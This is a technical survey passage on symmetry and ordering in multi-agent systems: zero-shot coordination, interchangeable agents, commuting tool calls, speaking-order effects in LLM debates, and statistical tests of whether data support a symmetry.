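More recent experiments have tested teams of different sizes. Patil and colleagues trained a policy on control tasks with four agents and used it without retraining in teams of two to eight. On a StarCraft-like benchmark, their design transferred to harder battles, but a version that replaced the ranking mask with ordinary random dropout won none, so random noise alone was not enough. Bousias and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed tasks across a range of swarm sizes, though their gains come from geometric symmetry as well as from treating the quadrotors as interchangeable.

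### Conventions that a stranger can't guess

Agents sometimes have to make matching choices. Agents that train together can do this by settling on an arbitrary convention, but the convention fails when they meet a partner from another team. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

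Two agents that train together will usually settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one, so agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and win 0.11 on average. They could win 0.9 every time by both choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one they can identify without having trained together.

*Other-play* trains agents to find such choices by randomly relabelling one partner's view of the game. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and J is their expected score, it maximises

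the average over all relabellings g of J(π₁, gπ₂),

where g covers the relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, these shuffle the nine equal levers. A policy that pulls one of the nine then scores 1/9 on average, while a policy that pulls the tenth scores 0.9. But if all ten levers paid 1, no policy could score more than 1/10, because nothing would distinguish any lever from the others.

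The main test for this method has been Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours, five ranks and a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents that train together may learn, for instance, that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). The colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes a training program that picks a random relabelling at the start of each game and shows one of the two players the whole game with the colours relabelled that way.

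A convention that gives "blue" a special meaning then fails in most games, because the partner may see the same hint as "red". Agents trained this way tend to use hints about rank instead. Relabelling the colours doesn't change these hints, and ranks aren't interchangeable, because players have to play the cards of each colour in order.

Later, *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) built the colour symmetry into the network. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widened the set of symmetries to include changes to a policy that preserve its expected score but aren't simple relabellings. Its agents, trained using 11 such transformations learned from the game, scored an average of 23.59 in Hanabi when partnered with transformed versions of themselves.

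Language models have similar trouble with conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal at no loss by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5.

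Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean "dog", and each described its choice as natural. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. With this information, GPT-5.2 as Alice went from removing the wall in about 75% of trials to only about 5%. It otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

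More capable models weren't reliably better at coordinating. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but it led some smaller models to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Giving all the models the same short text on general principles of coordination led them to choose the safe option consistently, but this remedy from Hayler and colleagues works only if independent developers agree to use it.

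### When are two agents interchangeable?

Identical agents may need different policies, so a symmetric environment and a symmetric policy are separate things. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition that keeps them apart. Let V(π) be the table of rewards that every agent can expect in every situation if the agents follow the policies π. Let g be a relabelling that can exchange the agents and, if necessary, their states, actions and observations. The environment has the symmetry g if

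V(gπ) = gV(π)

for every π. In other words, relabelling the policies and then evaluating them gives the same table as evaluating them first and then relabelling the results. Two agents have the same *structural type* if some such g maps one to the other.

In the assignment game, suppose agent 1 chooses parcel A with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. They succeed with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p),

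which stays the same when p and q swap. This is true for all p and q, so the two agents have the same type. The policy with p = 1 and q = 0 always succeeds, but swapping the agents turns it into a different policy, with p = 0 and q = 1. The environment therefore has a symmetry that this policy lacks. Policies that do have the symmetry satisfy p = q, and they succeed at most half the time.

Whether a policy is symmetric also depends on what else the relabelling exchanges. Wang and Lawry give the example of two agents in mirrored roles, where one turns right to avoid an obstacle on its left and the other turns left to avoid an obstacle on its right. The policies look different but match once we exchange left and right along with the agents. Conversely, suppose our two robots face each other with one parcel on either side, and both follow the deterministic rule "take the parcel on your right".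 They see the same scene but take different parcels because each one's right is the other's left.

Agents can share a reward without being interchangeable. If both agents receive 1 whenever agent 1 presses a button, and agent 2's action has no effect, they always receive the same reward but have different types. Even agents of the same type can't always be reordered freely. If the only symmetries of three agents are rotations of a ring, all three have the same type, but only three of the six reorderings are permitted. For ten agents in such a ring, symmetry would reduce the number of test cases by a factor of at most 10, compared with at most 3,628,800 if every reordering were permitted.

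The definition compares only expected rewards, which may not be enough for safety. In one of Wang and Lawry's examples, the next state is worth 0, 1 or 2. If agent 1 chooses action 0 and agent 2 chooses action 1, each state has a probability of 1/3. If they swap actions, the probabilities become 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. The average is 1 in both cases, and the two agents have the same type. But the probability of the worst state rises from 33% to 42%, so a tester looking for rare disasters would have to treat the agents as different.

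Wang and Lawry also assume that the agents share no source of randomness. They leave the user to choose which relabellings to consider, and they don't provide an algorithm for finding the symmetries.

Even when two agents have the same type, a tester can't always skip the case where they swap places. Suppose a tester has checked two warehouse robots of the same type with robot 1 at the loading door and robot 2 at the shelves. If the robots swap both places and policies, the environment's symmetry guarantees the same expected result. If they swap places but keep their own policies, the tester has to run another test, unless the policies are symmetric too.

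## When should the order of messages and actions matter?

The order in which two agents act can change the result, even though the order in which they are listed doesn't affect what either of them does. A system that treats messages or actions as an unordered set may therefore lose information it needs.

### When two actions can be swapped

Suppose an agent has to look up the weather in Nairobi and the price of a flight there. Neither search changes anything, so it gets the same two results in either order. Now suppose it has to back up a file and delete the original. A copy survives if it backs up the file first, but if it deletes the file first, the backup fails and the file is lost.

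*Reducing Commutativity Verification to Reachability with Differencing Abstractions* (2020) defines two operations as *commuting* if both orders lead to the same final state and each operation returns the same value in either order. For example, withdrawing $20 and $30 from an account that holds $100 leaves $50 in either order. But if each withdrawal returns the new balance, the two don't commute, because the $20 withdrawal returns 80 when it comes first and 50 when it comes second. An agent that reads this number may act differently afterwards.

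Whether two actions commute can also depend on the starting state. If the account holds only $40, whichever withdrawal comes first succeeds and the other fails. *Symbolic Partial-Order Execution for Testing Multi-Threaded Programs* (2020) uses the standard definition, in which two actions are independent only if they commute in every reachable state and neither can make the other possible or impossible.

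Testers of ordinary software can skip orders that are equivalent to one they have already run. *Unfolding-based Partial Order Reduction* (2015) treats two runs as equivalent if swapping adjacent actions that commute turns one into the other, because both runs then reach the same state. Suppose an agent has to back up and then delete three files. The six actions have 720 orders, and requiring each backup to come before its own deletion leaves 720/2³ = 90. If actions on different files commute, all 90 are equivalent and the tester can run just one. They might not commute on a nearly full disk, where deleting one file could make room for the backup of another.

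Agents increasingly make several tool calls in one step, which *W&D* (2026) recommends for research agents because it reduces waiting time. *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether one call has to wait for another. The model labels a dependency as hard if the later call needs a value that only the earlier one can supply, or needs something that the earlier one creates or changes. It labels the dependency as soft if the two calls merely tend to occur in a certain order.

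These criteria are narrower than the swapping test. Backing up a file and deleting it don't depend on each other's output, so the criteria, read literally, would let an agent do both at once. The judge would also have to check whether either call could destroy something the other needs.

Even actions that commute can interfere if their steps overlap. Suppose two agents each add one guest to a count of 10. Each reads 10, adds one and writes 11, so the final count is 11 instead of 12. When *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to the same shared entry at once, some updates silently overwrote others in all 20 trials. According to *Atomix* (2026), locking the entry during each call doesn't solve this, because another agent can still write between one agent's read and its write.

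*CoAgent* (2026) proposes a protocol that guarantees *serializability*, meaning that the result is one the agents could have produced by acting one at a time in some order. That would fix the guest count, since both orders give 12. But if one agent backs up a file while another deletes it, a serializable system can still lose the file, because deleting first is also a valid order.

### Writing down the permitted reorderings

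An agent's prompt usually has *partial symmetry*, meaning that only some of its parts can be reordered without changing its meaning. Suppose a prompt contains five tool descriptions, four unranked documents and a transcript of the agent's past actions. The tools have 5! = 120 orders and the documents have 4! = 24, so there are 120 × 24 = 2,880 equivalent prompts. The transcript's entries have to stay in order, because swapping a backup and a deletion would describe a different history.

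Before testing, the tester should write down which reorderings are permitted, what else has to change with them, and how the answer should respond.

| Part of the prompt | Permitted orders | What else has to change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools | 120 | any reference such as "the first tool" | same call |
| Four unranked documents | 24 | document numbers in the rest of the prompt | same answer, with citations renumbered |
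| Transcript | 1 | nothing | not applicable |

A reordering belongs in this table if the correct answer stays the same, whatever the model does. Three common features of prompts rule some reorderings out:

- **Ranking.** If a search engine listed the documents from most to least relevant, only the tools can move, which leaves 120 prompts. As with ranked vehicles, including each document's rank in its text makes all 2,880 equivalent again.
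- **Trust.** Suppose the prompt tells the agent to trust the first two documents, which come from company records, over the last two, which come from anonymous websites. The tester can swap documents only within each pair, which leaves 120 × 2 × 2 = 480 prompts. Labelling each document with its source, and referring to the labels in the instruction, would make all 24 document orders valid.
- **Roles.** If one agent plans and two identical agents review the plan, the tester can swap the reviewers' reports with each other but not with the plan.

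Combining seven swaps of neighboring items, four for the tools and three for the documents, can produce all 2,880 prompts. But applying each swap separately to the original prompt covers only eight of them, including the original.

These tests examine one decision after a fixed transcript. A tester can also shuffle the tools and run the agent from the beginning, but a different first action leads to a different transcript. The tester then has to compare final outcomes, such as whether the backup exists, instead of individual actions.

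### A vote among three agents

A system can depend on order even when none of the agents in it does. Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether to approve a change to some software. On their own, A would approve it and B and C would reject it. Each agent votes with the majority so far, or uses its own judgment if there are no earlier votes or they are tied. Neither this rule nor the code that counts the final votes depends on the order of the votes it receives.

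| Procedure | A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | approve | reject | reject | rejected 2–1 |
| A, then B, then C | approve | approve | approve | approved 3–0 |
| B, then A, then C | reject | reject | reject | rejected 3–0 |
| B, then C, then A | reject | reject | reject | rejected 3–0 |

The order matters because a scheduler sets the voting order, and later agents see the earlier votes. If the scheduler follows the order of agents in a settings file, reordering the file can reverse the decision.

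Choosing the speaking order at random would restore the symmetry, in the sense that reordering the file would no longer change the probability of either result. But A would go first a third of the time, so the system would approve the change in a third of runs even though two of the three agents would reject it on their own. In those runs, the 3–0 vote would look like strong agreement but reflect only A's judgment.

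The problem is smaller when agents are less deferential. Suppose each agent counts its own judgment as one vote and keeps it in a tie. With three agents, the change is now rejected in every order. But with five agents, if two who favor approval go first, the other three still follow them. The effect of speaking order therefore depends on how strongly real agents follow earlier answers.

### Experiments with language models

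*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168,480 agents based on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one condition, agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and the titles were in a new random order for each agent.

When the counts were hidden, most models chose about equally from all 48 places in the list, so the order of the titles had little effect. When the counts were visible, the order in which the agents acted had a large effect. For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's popularity with hidden counts did. This was true for all 13 models when the list was also sorted by popularity.

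More capable models deviated less from their independent choices, with a rank correlation of −0.85 when the list was sorted and −0.55 when it wasn't. In an earlier experiment with people, later choices moved closer to independent preferences in 15 of 16 groups, but Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent shift of this kind among the models. The people listened to songs, whereas the models read lyrics, so the comparison is only approximate.

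*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared models answering simultaneously with models taking turns. Pairs of models assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, with up to four rounds to reach agreement. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they agreed in the first round 66% of the time. When they took turns, they agreed nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first but only about 40% if GPT-4.1 did.

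When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict least often, in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models answered in sequence, it was the most likely to follow the others. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 had a 20% chance of giving a verdict, that chance would rise to about 70% after one other model gave it. A tester who measured conformity only with simultaneous answers would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.1 conforms the least.

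These disputes have no agreed correct answer, but *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of models on questions that have one. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. The study covered ten pairings of seven models on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | Stronger model's answer won |
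|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 41.3% | |
| Stronger model alone | 62.3% | |
| Team, stronger model last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Team, stronger model first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

The last column covers questions on which the two models initially disagreed and the team chose one of their answers. Moving the stronger model from last to first increased its influence by 21 percentage points but the team's accuracy by only about 2.3.

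Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but the experiment can't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of not facing a majority. When the stronger model spoke last, it had already seen answers from two copies of the same weaker model, which were likely to agree with each other. Putting the stronger model in the middle would have helped distinguish these effects. Instructing it to be less agreeable when it spoke last recovered 9.6 points of influence and 1.6 points of accuracy.

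Majorities seem to have a separate effect, especially on small models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of a model's seven peers sided with it against a wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters behaved much like the vote-counting agents in the example, adopting the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies, 29.2% with one and 3.5% with four. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7.1% of the time with no allies, and less often with each added ally.

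Speaking later can also be an advantage. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) had three Qwen-3.5-9B agents plan a trip together, and ran each meeting three times so that every agent spoke in every position. When the agents' preferences conflicted, the second and third speakers' proposals were accepted more often than the first speaker's, probably because later speakers had learned what the others wanted. In this case the order carried useful information, and hiding the earlier messages would have removed it.

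The effect of speaking order can also fade during a conversation, or show up in one outcome but not another. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. The first speaker shifted the attitudes expressed early in the debate, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, speaking first did not significantly change the cost of the schedule, but first speakers revealed more private information. Their average excess privacy loss was 4.71, compared with 3.78 for later speakers.

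### Turn-taking rules

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests a random or rotating speaking order to stop early speakers from dominating. As in the three-agent vote, this gives every agent the same chance of going first but doesn't make the later answers independent of the earlier ones.

When agents answer simultaneously, their first-round answers are independent. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) notes that this reduces order bias but requires another step to reconcile conflicting answers. If the agents read one another's answers before a second round, each prompt must present those answers in some order. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which the answers placed later had more influence, so a designer may have to vary this order too.

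Hiding the running total also helps. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents based on four leading models voted on answers to graduate-level science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when the agents couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% when they could. Some of the 54.1% is expected even if votes don't influence each other, because a good answer is likely to attract both the first vote and later ones.

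### Assuming a symmetry that isn't there

Building in permutation symmetry can make a model worse if the correct answer depends on order. Suppose a model reads transcripts that contain one backup and one deletion, and predicts whether a copy of the file survives. If it treats the entries as a set, it gives the same answer for both orders, so it passes every permutation test. But when the two orders are equally common, it is right only half the time, no matter how much data it has. When the backup comes first in 95% of transcripts, the model can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting that a copy survives, but it then misses every lost file.

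*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this *incorrect* symmetry and distinguishes it from *extrinsic* symmetry, where the reordered inputs never occur in practice. For example, no real transcript has a tool's result before the call that produced it. A model that ignored this order could still answer correctly on every real input, and the constraint might even help it learn.

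A model with an incorrect symmetry minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the correct outputs over each orbit. If a surviving copy counts as 1, a lost file counts as 0, and both orders are equally common, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, explain that more data cannot remove this error, because averaging over the false symmetry makes the model converge on the wrong function. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves similar lower bounds for classification and for equivariant outputs.

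Assuming a symmetry that is only approximately true can still help when data is scarce. In Elesedy and Zaidi's linear example, averaging the weights for ten inputs lowers the expected error by 9σ²/(m − 11), where m is the number of training examples and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose the correct weights differ slightly, so that averaging them also adds a fixed error of 0.05σ². Averaging then lowers the total error if there are fewer than 191 examples and raises it if there are more. The error falls by about 0.18σ² with 50 examples and rises by about 0.04σ² with 1,000.

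*Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of a different statistical problem. The larger the sample, the less asymmetry a researcher could safely ignore. The paper recommends testing a symmetry before imposing it.

### Testing whether the data support a symmetry

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model has a symmetry. Christie and Aston instead test whether the correct outputs in a dataset have it, which a developer can do before training a model. Their main test assumes that the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. For invariance, it works like this:

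1. Pick an example at random and apply a reordering that supposedly makes no difference.
2. Find the example in the dataset whose input is closest to the reordered one.
3. Compare the two recorded outputs. If the symmetry holds, they can differ by at most L times the distance, plus noise.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the difference exceeds the limit by more than a chosen threshold. Then calculate how likely such a high count would be if noise were the only cause.

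For example, suppose the speeds (4, 9, 2) have a recorded risk of 0.8. Reversing the list gives (2, 9, 4), and the closest scene in the dataset is (2, 9, 4.5), with a recorded risk of 0.3. If the symmetry holds and L is 0.1, the two risks should differ by at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, but they differ by 0.5. One such case could be noise. But if noise exceeds the threshold in at most 5% of comparisons, the probability of 12 or more such cases in 100 is at most about 0.4%, so finding that many would be strong evidence against the symmetry.

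Christie and Aston also give a version that handles unknown L but needs more computation. On images of handwritten digits, the main test correctly rejected mirror symmetry for all seven digits that look different in a mirror. One run with 6,131 images took 75 seconds on a laptop.

Failing to reject a symmetry doesn't prove that it holds. The test found no evidence against rotating the digit 6, although an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. The dataset for each digit contained only that digit and its mirror images, so there were no 9s to compare it with. More data can't fully solve this, because an asymmetric function can be so close to a symmetric one that no finite sample distinguishes them. Christie and Aston therefore say that a developer still needs evidence from knowledge of the subject.

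The test also needs examples in different orders. If a car's software always lists the nearest vehicle first, the dataset may contain no scene close to a reordered one, in which case it can't show whether the correct answer depends on the order. This is called *distributional* symmetry breaking, and *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found a high degree of it in every benchmark dataset it examined.

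When only some reorderings are valid, a developer can test several sets of them. *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices* (Christie and Aston, 2023) uses such tests to estimate the largest symmetry the data support. With enough data, the estimate is unlikely to include a symmetry that doesn't exist, though it may miss a real one.

The test is harder to apply to an agent's prompts because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts or to choose L. For actions, a developer can check the symmetry more directly by running both orders from the same starting state in an isolated copy of the system, then comparing the final states and everything the tools returned. Matching results show the symmetry only for that starting state, so the developer should also test states where one action might block the other, such as a nearly full disk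 or an almost empty account.
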